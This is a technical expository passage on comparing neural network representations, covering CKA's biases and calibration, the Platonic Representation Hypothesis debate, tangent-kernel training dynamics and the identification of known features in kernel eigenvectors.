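In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) scored each test image on the dominant component. Most scores were small, but a few images, which they called *dominant datapoints*, had scores orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one 164-layer network these images all had blue backgrounds, but in another, trained with a different seed, they had white backgrounds, which is why the two networks' blocks did not match.

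A single image can raise the CKA between two otherwise unrelated layers from 0 to nearly 1. Suppose each layer sorts 100 images into two equal groups, so that its Gram matrix has a single pattern with eigenvalue 100, and the two groupings are unrelated. CKA is then 0. Now add an image to which both layers respond with a vector of length 30, perpendicular to their other responses. After centring, this image adds the same pattern, with eigenvalue 891, to both matrices. CKA rises to 891² / (891² + 100²), or about 0.99, although the layers' groupings of the other 100 images are still unrelated.

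Two experiments support the explanation. Leaving the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison eliminated the block in all three training runs tested, and in one run, leaving out 1% was enough. The researchers also made single-colour images by filling each with the colour of a photograph's top-left pixel. Blue images strongly activated the network whose dominant datapoints were blue, but white ones did not, and the other network showed the reverse. On microscope images of tissue, the dominant datapoints had other simple traits, such as large dark spots.

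The block reflected these layers' very strong response to certain backgrounds, but it didn't show that the layers treated most images alike. The networks didn't need it, since penalising the dominant component removed the block without reducing accuracy on new images. Varying the colours of the training images also weakened the block.

Similar heatmaps have since appeared for language models. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) found blocks in the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B and interpreted them as redundancy that leaves room for compression. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in chat versions of LLaMA2, CKA between nearby layers closely followed how well their top three principal components agreed. Many language models have huge activations on the first token,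 so a block could again come from a few outliers. Recomputing CKA without those outliers would test this, and deleting layers tests redundancy more directly than a heatmap does.

### Scores for unrelated representations

CKA is rarely 0 even when two representations have nothing to do with each other. To find the chance level, keep K fixed and shuffle the inputs of L, so that cat in one network pairs with, say, truck in the other. Averaged over all possible shufflings, L becomes a multiple of the centring matrix H, with the same diagonal sum as before. The average CKA then works out as

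average CKA = √(PR_K · PR_L) / (n − 1)

where PR_K and PR_L are the participation ratios of the two centred matrices. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) use this classical result in *From Plato to Aristotle*. In the four-input example, PR is 1.47, so the original has an average CKA of 1.47/3 = 0.49 with a shuffled copy of itself. With the size-only representation the average is 0.40. The score of 0.24 in the earlier table is therefore lower than chance.

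The formula explains why wide layers and small samples inflate CKA. For two independent Gaussian clouds with equal variance in each of 1,000 dimensions, the earlier approximation nd/(n + d) for the participation ratio gives an average CKA of about 0.92 with 100 inputs, 0.50 with 1,000 and 0.09 with 10,000.

This is a serious problem in neuroscience, where a brain scan may record thousands of values for a few hundred images. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared two image classifiers with recordings from people looking at the same pictures. Raw CKA rose steadily through the classifiers' layers, but it rose in much the same way after the researchers shuffled the brain data so that the pictures no longer matched. The rise alone was therefore not evidence that the classifiers and the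 brain represented the pictures similarly. For magnetic recordings (MEG), the scores were equal for shuffled and correctly paired data.

Noise can raise or lower the CKA score. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise to a representation raised its raw CKA with another. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that heavy noise in one of two otherwise identical representations can lower their CKA to about √(k/n) or less, where k is the number of dimensions without noise. These results are compatible because heavy noise moves CKA towards its chance level, which may be above or below the original score.

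Much of the inflation comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, because every input is similar to itself however the inputs are paired. One remedy, *debiased CKA*, drops the diagonals and adjusts the centring to match. It ranges from −1 to 1 and averages 0 over all shufflings. Using it, Murphy and colleagues found no alignment for random or shuffled data, a small positive alignment for functional MRI, and none for MEG.

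### Whether large models converge

These corrections matter for the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks trained on different data, such as images and text, converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. Part of the evidence was that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

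Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out two ways larger models could get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Larger models are wider, which raises the chance level of CKA. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers. The maximum of many chance scores tends to be larger than the maximum of a few.

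Their *null calibration* corrects for both:

1. Compute the score exactly as it would be reported, including the maximum over layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffling for all its layers, and repeat the whole computation. Do this many times (200 in their simulations).
3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in one list and find the threshold τ that marks its top 5%.
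4. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score stays at 1. In the four-input example, the tied version scores 0.86 under the correct pairing and under a third of all shufflings, so its calibrated score is 0. Four inputs are too few to distinguish that agreement from chance.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. They also measured neighbour overlap, the average share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. The overlap expected by chance is about 10/1,023, or 1%, regardless of layer width, and the correlation between overlap and capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. They conclude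 that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall geometry, and call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*.

Other researchers have challenged both halves of that conclusion. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that comparing ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs is a coarse test, because the nearest caption may not be very close. With 15 million inputs, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language was stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. So the two kinds of model agree on broad neighbourhoods but not on fine distinctions within them.

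Koepke and colleagues also measured which eigenvectors the agreement came from, using ImageNet photographs and detailed captions. The three leading eigenvectors carried 80% of the weight in CKA. When they kept only these three, the rank correlation between the two models' pairwise distances was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The weaker eigenvectors were similar across models of the same type, so they weren't just noise. A high CKA between an image model and a text model may therefore mean little more than that both separate the same few broad categories.

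The other challenge comes from taking the maximum over layers. Shi and colleagues show that the calibration threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance level, even if another pair has the highest real score. Suppose one pair has a CKA of 0.5 and a chance level of 0.1, and another has a CKA of 0.45 and a chance level of 0.4. The maximum is 0.5 and the threshold is about 0.4, so the calibrated score is 0.17, whereas the first pair alone would score 0.44. If the chance level of the widest-spread layers grows faster with model size than the real scores do, calibration can erase or even reverse a trend.

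They tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the maximum CKA with vision models, averaged over the vision models.

| Language model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

Pythia was the only family to keep its trend and the only one in which raw CKA grew faster than the chance level. When the researchers used only the middle layer or only the last layer, calibration didn't change the sign of the trend in any family. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry is still an open question.

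That verdict is fair, but it isn't evidence that the models do converge. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each in this comparison, too few for a significant trend. Calibrating every pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which the researchers had not predicted. The results also depend heavily on how the activations are preprocessed. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in CKA above its chance level was 0.70 with the original study's preprocessing, which limits extreme values, and −1.00 without that step.

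A third proposal, from *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), compares *minimum spanning trees*, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs without forming a loop. The paper treats agreement between trees as evidence of shared global structure. But a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared by the trees of vision and language models, so most of the agreement is neighbour overlap.

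### The same score with a different internal organization

Even a well-calibrated CKA near 1 does not determine what each neuron responds to. In the four-input example, rotating the activation vectors by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to a mixture of kind and size, yet CKA with the original is exactly 1.

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks to recognize handwritten digits and gave half of them an extra objective that pushed each hidden neuron to specialize in one digit. Both groups classified about 98.5% of the digits correctly. Their CKA with ordinary networks was also the same, at 0.976, but a measure that compares how neurons cluster by their responses was 0.958 for the networks without the extra objective and 0.502 for those with it.

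The networks also differed in the paths by which neurons contributed to the output. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8% accuracy and the specialized ones 28.2%. This difference is small and was not significant at any single level of blur. The extra objective changed several things at once, including how sharply neurons responded, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes CKA misses. It does show that matching CKA scores are not enough to conclude that two networks work the same way internally.

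Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that CKA and similar measures were never meant to establish that two networks share the same mechanism, and that earlier work had already linked these measures to what a linear readout can decode. Ignoring rotations also lets CKA match layers whose neurons are arranged differently. Their criticism therefore applies to researchers who take a high score as evidence of a shared mechanism, for example when they call a network a faithful model of a brain area.

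Under some conditions, two networks whose representations agree must also have matching neurons. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, consider networks whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Each neuron's output bends at zero, and an invertible linear map can't remove the bend. Suppose a linear map relates two networks exactly, both before the neurons apply this function and at the next layer. Then every bend that affects the next layer in one network must have a counterpart in the other, so the neurons that produce these bends must match one to one, apart from scale.

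The theorem guarantees a match for at least m of a layer's d neurons, where m is the smallest number of bending neurons with which the layer could still solve the task. When the task is hard and the network has no neurons to spare, m is close to d, so nearly all the neurons must match. If the task needs only 100 of 4,000 neurons, the theorem guarantees a match for only 2.5% of them. Recognizing digits is easy and a network can do it in many ways, so the theorem is compatible with the experiment by Bertram and colleagues. A high CKA isn't enough to meet the theorem's condition, because a representation can score 0.97 after losing one of its two properties, which no invertible linear map can restore.

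## The tangent kernel and how training changes it

Unlike an activation kernel, the *tangent kernel* compares how a network's outputs on two inputs would respond to small changes in its parameters. For a network with one output f(x), let ∇f(x) be the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters, a vector with one entry per parameter. Then

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the tangent kernel in 2018 to analyse very wide networks. Researchers call it *empirical* when they compute it on an actual network. *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021) introduced the name *after kernel* for the version computed at the end of training.

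### What a training step on one input does to another

Suppose we train on a single input x′ with label y′, using the loss ½(f(x′) − y′)². One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′). If the step is small, the output on another input x changes by the inner product of that parameter change with ∇f(x):

change in f(x) ≈ −η · (f(x′) − y′) · K(x, x′)

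The tangent kernel therefore measures whether a training step on one input changes the output on another, and in which direction.

Suppose the network in the four-input example outputs a weighted sum of its two neurons, and training changes only those two weights. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is then the activation vector, so the tangent kernel is the same Gram matrix as before. If the output for cat is 1 too low and η is 0.01, one step on cat raises its output by 0.05 and dog's by 0.03, and lowers car's by 0.03 and truck's by 0.05.

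If training also changes earlier layers, their weights add further terms. The activation kernel of the last hidden layer is one term in a sum over all the layers, as *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) points out. In a two-layer linear network f(x) = a·Wx, for instance,

K(x, x′) = (Wx)·(Wx′) + |a|² (x·x′)

The first term is the activation kernel of the hidden layer, and the second comes from the weights W below it. Because of the second term, training on one input can still change the network's output on another when their hidden activations are perpendicular.

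### Why networks learn some patterns faster than others

Now train on all n inputs at once, with half the sum of squared errors as the loss. Let e be the vector of errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Every input contributes to the change in every output, so one step changes the outputs by about −ηKe, and the new errors are

e − ηKe = (I − ηK)e

Write e as a weighted sum of the eigenvectors of K. Each step multiplies the part along eigenvector i by 1 − ηλᵢ. If K stays nearly fixed, the fraction of that part left after t steps is

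(1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ

After ten steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ falls to 0.001 of its initial value when ηλ is 0.5, but only to 0.90 when ηλ is 0.01. Researchers call this tendency to fit patterns with large eigenvalues first *spectral bias*. If ηλ exceeds 2, the error along that eigenvector grows with every step, so the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate.

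In the four-input example, the label "is a cat" has equal components along all three patterns. With η = 0.03 and outputs that start at zero, ten training steps leave 0.1% of the error along the animal–vehicle pattern and 28% along the size pattern. The error along the third pattern doesn't shrink at all, because that pattern's eigenvalue is zero.

The bias toward eigenvectors with large eigenvalues also holds for other losses and when the kernel changes, although the formula for t steps assumes squared error and a fixed kernel. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) show in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* that for any differentiable loss, a small gradient step changes the outputs along each eigenvector by −ηλᵢ times the loss gradient along it, where λᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the kernel K at the current parameters.

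In *Spectral Reach*, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) measured the bias in Llama 2-architecture models that they trained on short stories and on predicting images pixel by pixel. Their *spectral position* is the average of the eigenvalue shares pᵢ, weighted by how much of the current loss gradient lies along each eigenvector. In the "is a cat" example, the spectral position falls from 0.33 to 0.014 over the ten steps. It can be calculated from the lengths of a few gradients without building K, so it is practical for larger models.

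In these models, spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training, and larger models reached lower values. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that larger models can learn from weaker patterns. The larger models also had lower losses, which supports this conclusion. A low spectral position alone wouldn't be enough, since most of the remaining error in the cat example lies along a pattern the model can never learn.

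### Fixed and changing kernels

In a very wide network with suitably scaled starting weights, the parameters move so little during training that the gradients, and therefore the kernel, stay close to their initial values. With squared error, training then converges to the kernel regression solution for that initial kernel, as *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) explains. Researchers say training is in the *lazy* regime when the kernel barely changes, and in the *rich* or *feature-learning* regime when it changes substantially.

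Only the rich regime is of much interest for studying learned features. A fixed kernel depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the inputs, but not on the labels. Its eigenvectors would be the same whether the network learned to recognize animals or sizes, and training would change only how much each eigenvector contributes to the output.

The scale of a network's output, as well as its width, helps determine the regime. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, divided the output of a wide ResNet by a constant and raised the learning rate to compensate. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the kernel hardly changed when the constant was 1, but when the constant was large, the kernel changed a great deal and the loss fell faster.

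The change in the kernel can make a large difference to accuracy. In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) trained a network to use a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. The network's mean error was 2.11 kelvin. Kernel regression had an error of 2.24 kelvin with the trained network's tangent kernel and 21.7 kelvin with the untrained network's.

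A kernel can also keep changing after the network has fitted its training data. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy is perfect. They study networks trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. If the kernel is fixed, the penalty leaves a fraction c/(λᵢ + c) of the label's component along eigenvector i unlearned, where c is proportional to the strength of the penalty. With c = 1, the unlearned fraction is 6% for an eigenvalue of 16 and 20% for an eigenvalue of 4. In their theory, the leftover errors keep strengthening the kernel along the patterns the task needs, until the network generalizes.

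The theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues confirmed this on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder) across an 84-by-90 grid of settings. They acknowledge that linear models with fixed features can have the same timing, so the timing is not evidence for a changing kernel. They also saw the kernel reorganize after training accuracy had levelled off, which is stronger evidence.

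### Alignment with the labels

The usual measure of how well a kernel matches a vector of labels y is

A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ · ‖y‖²)

Apart from centring, this is the CKA between K and the table of label products yyᵀ. In the four-input example, A is 0.97 for "animal" and 0.40 for "is a cat". A can rise because the eigenvectors turn towards the labels or because eigenvectors that already match the labels gain larger eigenvalues.

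Shan and Bordelon use a toy model to show why training might increase alignment. In their model, the gradient vectors themselves move, at a rate γ, in the direction that most reduces the loss after the next step. The sum K + γeeᵀ then stays constant throughout training. If the outputs start at zero, e goes from −y to zero, so the kernel ends as

K_final = K_initial + γyyᵀ

For the label "is a cat", setting γ = 100 raises A from 0.40 to 0.98. The new kernel can also express the one third of the label that the old kernel could not.

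Baratin and colleagues observed a similar change in real networks. They trained VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and computed the tangent kernel on batches of 100 images. Since the network has ten outputs per image, the kernel matrix has 1,000 rows and columns. By the time training accuracy reached 100%, the average eigenvalue had grown more than a hundredfold, and the larger eigenvalues had grown fastest. The entropy-based effective rank had fallen to less than a tenth of its initial value, and the top 40 eigenvalues accounted for more than 70% of the total. CKA with the labels also rose, and it passed 0.5 in several intermediate layers when the kernel was computed from a single layer's parameters.

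The spectrum changed in much the same way on test images, so the concentration was not specific to the training images. The researchers also added 1,000 randomly labelled digits to 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits. Alignment rose faster and further for the ordinary digits, which suggests that the kernel adapts first to patterns that many examples share.

In one experiment, a six-layer network was trained to tell whether points in a square fell inside a circle. After training, some of the leading eigenvectors of its tangent kernel followed the circle's boundary. The ratio of the twentieth eigenvalue to the first had fallen from 1.5% to 0.2%.

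### Alignment before the loss falls

The eigenvectors can finish turning before the loss has noticeably fallen. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this *silent alignment*, and it requires small starting weights. Take the two-layer linear network again, with labels y = sβ·x, where β is a direction of length 1 and s is the strength of the signal. While the weights are tiny, the outputs stay near zero and the loss hardly moves, but every update pushes W towards β. The kernel soon becomes a multiple of

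x·x′ + (β·x)(β·x′)

The second term has the pattern of the labels. With a learning rate of 1, it emerges after a time of about 1/s, but the loss starts to fall only after about ln(s/σ²)/s, where σ is the scale of the starting weights. For s = 1 and σ = 0.01, that is about nine times as long. From then on, the kernel only grows in overall size.

Atanasov and colleagues tested this in a two-layer nonlinear network on 1,000 MNIST images of 0s and 1s, which they first *whitened* to give the data equal variance in every direction. Alignment levelled off around time 50, and the loss began to change around time 300. They saw the same order of events on whitened CIFAR-10 images, including in a wide ResNet trained on 100 of them.

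Whitening matters because, when the input variances are unequal, W turns first towards Σβ, where Σ is the input covariance matrix, and only later towards β. Suppose the variances are 4 and 1 and β is at 45 degrees to the first axis. Then Σβ is at 14 degrees, so W has to turn another 31 degrees while the loss is falling. In a nonlinear network trained on partly whitened CIFAR-10 images, alignment also kept changing as the loss fell.

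### Larger learning rates and stronger alignment

Larger learning rates move more of the labels' power into the leading eigenvectors and raise the alignment score A of the whole kernel. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* found both effects by comparing networks trained at different learning rates from the same initial weights to about the same loss. The effects appeared in a four-layer fully connected network, a vision transformer, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, and in BERT-small, a language model, on 1,024 film reviews.

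The likely cause is instability. With a large enough learning rate η, the largest eigenvalue grows to about 2/η, where errors begin to grow, and then oscillates around that value. Researchers call this the *edge of stability*. Alignment rose mainly while the largest eigenvalue was falling. In the fully connected network, alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step during three such periods, but changed by only +0.0003 and −0.0014 per step in the two periods between them. In VGG-11, alignment rose by 0.10 while the eigenvalue fell for three steps, and by only 0.016 over the next 27 steps.

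The paper derives the mechanism for a two-layer linear network, whose kernel is approximately c²XXᵀ + vvᵀ. Here X contains the inputs, and v is nearly parallel to the labels by the time the oscillations become large. The oscillations shrink c² but lengthen v, so the labels account for more of the kernel. The researchers also replaced gradient descent with a smooth approximation that represents the effect of the oscillations as an explicit penalty on the curvature of the loss. Removing this penalty partway through training led to lower alignment, which supports a causal link between the oscillations and alignment.

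Most of these experiments used the whole data set for each update. With random batches of 256 or 1,024 images, larger learning rates still gave stronger alignment. But the eigenvalues don't rise and fall in clear cycles with random batches, so the experiments don't show whether the same mechanism is responsible.

### Whether the final kernel reproduces the network

If the final kernel captures what the network learned, kernel regression with it on the training labels should give the network's own predictions. This can't be exactly true in general. For squared error and very small steps, the trained network's output is

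f(x) = f₀(x) + η ∫ Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) · (yᵢ − fₜ(xᵢ)) dt

where f₀ is the output before training, and Kₜ and fₜ are the kernel and the output at time t. Kernels from every stage of training contribute, as *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) emphasizes. Using only the final kernel is accurate if the output starts near zero and the kernel changes only in overall size once the errors begin to shrink, as in silent alignment.

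Experiments by Atanasov and colleagues are consistent with this. On whitened data, regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's predictions on new images, but regression with the initial kernel did not. As the data became less whitened, the final kernel's predictions matched the network's less closely, though still much better than the initial kernel's did.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a convolutional network to distinguish dogs from horses. When they refitted its final kernel to the same training images, the accuracy was very close to the network's. They also kept each kernel fixed while increasing the number n of labelled images, and fitted a power law n^(−β) to the test error.

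| Model | Exponent β | Fall in error when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Network, retrained for each n | 0.307 | 19.2% |
| Kernel of an infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 13.7% |
| Kernel before training | 0.185 | 12.0% |
| Final kernel after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | 6.9% |
| Final kernel after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | 6.5% |

The trained kernels have the lowest exponents, probably because they already contain information from their training images, so extra labels help less. A kernel with a low exponent can still perform well, and the kernel trained on 64,000 images outperformed the one trained on 16,000. But no fixed kernel improved as quickly as the network, whose own kernel kept improving up to about a million training images.

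Vyas and colleagues also found that the kernel improved throughout most of training. They saw no slowdown on logarithmic scales, although earlier studies had concluded that the kernel changes rapidly for a few epochs (passes through the data) and then more slowly. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) likewise reports that the test loss of a ResNet fell faster than its final kernel predicted.

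Matching accuracy is a weak test of the hypothesis. Two classifiers that each get 90% of 1,000 images right can disagree on as many as 200 of them. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead measures the rank correlation between the probabilities that the network and the kernel model gave to the correct class of each input. It also counts how often the two made the same mistake. The probabilities were consistently correlated, including for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and BERT-base on judging whether sentences are grammatical. These kernels were approximations, since the exact matrix for 50,000 images and ten classes would have 250 billion entries.

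Some of the agreement follows from the definition of the kernel. For ReLU networks without bias terms, Pracher and colleagues use the identity

f(x) = θ·∇f(x) / D

where θ contains all the parameters and D is the number of weight layers. The network's function is therefore always a linear function of its own gradients, whatever it has learned. Regression with the final kernel can express that function, and the experiments test whether it also finds it from the training labels.

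### Why labels are not hidden features

Alignment with the labels alone is not evidence about hidden features, the properties a network computes on the way to its answer. For example, an image classifier might recognize vehicles by detecting wheels, but a leading eigenvector that separates vehicles from animals wouldn't reveal this. In Shan and Bordelon's toy model, the term yyᵀ appears for any labels, even random ones, and contains no information about how a network computes them.

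Patterns that the labels don't contain are more informative. The tangent kernel of the superconductor network, whose training labels were only temperatures, placed CeCoIn₅ near YbRh₂Si₂. These compounds share no elements, but both are heavy-fermion materials, in which electrons behave as if they had a much larger mass. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this pair while exploring the kernel, so it is a suggestive example and not a systematic test. A stronger test would use a network whose hidden features researchers already know.

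## Whether tangent-kernel eigenvectors match known features

Researchers have compared tangent-kernel eigenvectors with features they recognize or already know a network has learned. An early comparison came from research on why image classifiers are easy to fool.

### Robust features at the top of the spectrum

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, studied adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. They used the fact that kernel regression on labels y gives a sum of n functions, one for each eigenvector uᵢ:

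fᵢ(x) = (uᵢ·y)/λᵢ · Σⱼ uᵢⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

Here uᵢⱼ is the entry of uᵢ for training input xⱼ. Tsilivis and Kempe treated each fᵢ as a feature. They called it useful if its sign predicted the labels of new images better than guessing, and robust if it still predicted some of them correctly after an attack on that feature.

On CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and planes, the first five features looked similar across seven architectures. One seemed to follow an image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many others were useful but fragile, and looked like noise to people.

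A short calculation suggests why. If an attack moves the gradient vector ∇f(x) by at most δ, then fᵢ changes by at most |uᵢ·y|δ/√λᵢ. The typical size of fᵢ on the training inputs is |uᵢ·y|/√n, so the relative change is at most δ√(n/λᵢ). This limit is ten times higher for an eigenvalue 100 times smaller. In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) prove a version of the pattern for tangent-kernel features.

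These kernels came from formulas for infinitely wide networks, so their eigenvectors don't reflect anything a network learned. Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked the empirical kernel of a convolutional network during adversarial training, in which every update uses images altered to fool the network. More of the kernel's weight was in its top 20 eigenvalues than during ordinary training, and the kernel stopped rotating much earlier.

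A robust feature can still be a shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) applies the same definition of a feature to data with deliberate shortcuts. In one data set, 95% of the training digits from 0 to 4 had a small patch in the corner, but only 5% of the digits from 5 to 9 did. In small convolutional networks, the features with large eigenvalues responded mainly to the patch. For photographs of birds, they responded mainly to the background.

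Lim and colleagues prove for linear networks that clusters containing more of the inputs have larger eigenvalues. If the cluster means are perpendicular and have length 1, a cluster containing a share π of the data has eigenvalue s² + π, where s² is the average variance within clusters. After training, the output weights that cluster's direction by π/(s² + π). With s² = 0.1, a cluster with 95% of the data has eigenvalue 1.05 and weight 0.90, and one with 5% has eigenvalue 0.15 and weight 0.33. The largest eigenvalues therefore tend to correspond to features that most training inputs share, including shortcuts.

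### Kernels for one output or one layer

In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025, revised 2026), Lin looked for known features in the empirical kernels of trained networks. A network with C outputs has C gradients for every input, so its tangent kernel has an entry for each pair of inputs and each pair of outputs. Lin reduced this to an ordinary Gram matrix in two ways. The *per-class* kernel uses the gradients of a single output and has one row for each of the n inputs. The *flattened* kernel has one row for each combination of an input and an output, or nC rows.

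Either version can be *layerwise*, meaning that it includes only the gradients for one layer's parameters. Suppose a weight matrix W multiplies the incoming activations r(x), and let g(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to the product Wr(x). The gradient with respect to W is then g(x)r(x)ᵀ, and the layerwise kernel is

K_W(x, x′) = (g(x)·g(x′)) · (r(x)·r(x′))

The first factor measures whether the output depends on this layer in the same way for both inputs. The second is the linear activation kernel of the incoming layer. For the unembedding, a transformer's last matrix, g(x) is the same for every input if no normalization follows. The per-class kernel is then exactly an activation kernel, and its eigenvectors are those of PCA without centring.

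### Lanczos iteration

Let J be the matrix with one row of gradients for each input, so that K = JJᵀ. With 1,024 inputs and 270 million parameters, J would take up about 1,100 gigabytes. Lanczos iteration finds the leading eigenvectors of K without storing J, because it only needs to multiply K by vectors.

To compute Kv, first find Jᵀv, which is the gradient of the weighted sum of outputs Σᵢ vᵢf(xᵢ). Then multiply J by the result w, which gives the rate at which each output changes as the parameters move along w. Standard software for training networks can do both. The iteration works as follows:

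1. Choose a random vector q₁ of length 1.
2. Multiply the newest vector by K, subtract the parts that lie along the earlier vectors and the newest one, and rescale what remains to length 1. This is the next vector.
3. After m vectors, build the small m-by-m table with entries qᵢᵀKqⱼ and find its eigenvectors.
4. Use the entries of each small eigenvector as weights to combine q₁ to q_m. The result approximates an eigenvector of K.

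In the four-input example, with (1, 0, 0, 0) as the starting vector, the estimate of the largest eigenvalue is 5 with one vector, 15.4 with two and exactly 16 with three. Lin runs 2k steps to get k eigenvectors. The method works best for large, well-separated eigenvalues and is less reliable at distinguishing nearly equal ones.

### Modular addition

Lin's clearest test uses a network that adds two numbers a and b from 0 to 28 and outputs the remainder when the sum is divided by p = 29. The input represents each number by 29 entries, with a single 1 marking its value. The network has one hidden layer of 512 neurons that square their inputs. Lin trained it on 70% of the 841 possible pairs, and it grokked around epoch 90.

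Gromov had worked out in 2023 how such a network can solve the task. Each hidden neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the result. Leaving out phases and writing w = 2πk/29 for a whole number k, the square contains the product

2 cos(wa) cos(wb) = cos(w(a + b)) + cos(w(a − b))

The output layer combines the waves in a + b so that they reinforce each other only at the correct answer. The waves in a − b are a by-product that cancels out and doesn't appear in the labels.

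There are 14 distinct frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, so each of the four families (a, b, a + b and a − b) has 28 functions. The trained network's spectrum had two blocks of 56 eigenvalues with a sharp drop after each, and 56 is the number of functions in two families. Lin measured the overlap between a block and a family by summing the squared inner products of the block's eigenvectors with the family's functions. The sum is 28 if the block contains the whole family.

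| | Families for a and b | Families for a + b and a − b | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 27.5 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Second block | 0.3 | 26.5 | 1.8 |

The chance level is what one would expect, since 56 × 28 / 841 is about 1.9.

The individual eigenvectors did not match individual waves, because the eigenvalues within a block are nearly equal. To separate the waves, Lin sorted the directions in the first block by how much they change between neighbouring values of a, measured by the sum of (v(a + 1, b) − v(a, b))² over all pairs. This sum is 0 for a function of b alone. For a wave in a with unit norm and frequency k, it is 2 − 2cos(2πk/29), which rises from 0.05 at the lowest frequency to 3.99 at the highest. Repeating this for b gave directions that matched the waves one to one. A similar method approximately separated the waves in a + b and a − b.

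The 2026 ICML version of *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* reports that alignment with the features changed fastest near the onset of grokking. An earlier version shows that the second drop in the spectrum appeared at that point for four values of p. The eigenvectors had begun to align with the features well before then and continued to do so afterwards, so the sudden change was in the eigenvalues.

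### A block that exists before training

The first block already exists in the untrained network, which Lin attributes to how the inputs represent numbers. Two different pairs have a nonzero inner product only if they share a or b, and the first-layer kernel contains that inner product as a factor.

With random weights and many neurons, the first-layer kernel of one output is roughly proportional to (x·x′)², which is 4 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs that share one number and 0 for all others. The matrix of these values has eigenvalue 60 for the constant pattern, 31 for 56 patterns and 2 for the remaining 784. The 56 patterns span the functions of a alone or b alone that average to zero. The block, its size and the drop after it therefore follow from the data and the architecture, without any training.

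The calculation also weakens the evidence for waves. The 28 waves in the variable a span every function of a that averages to zero, including ones that only mark whether a is 3. An overlap of 27.5 therefore means the block contains nearly all information about a, in whatever form. Sorting such a block by smoothness always produces waves, even for an untrained network.

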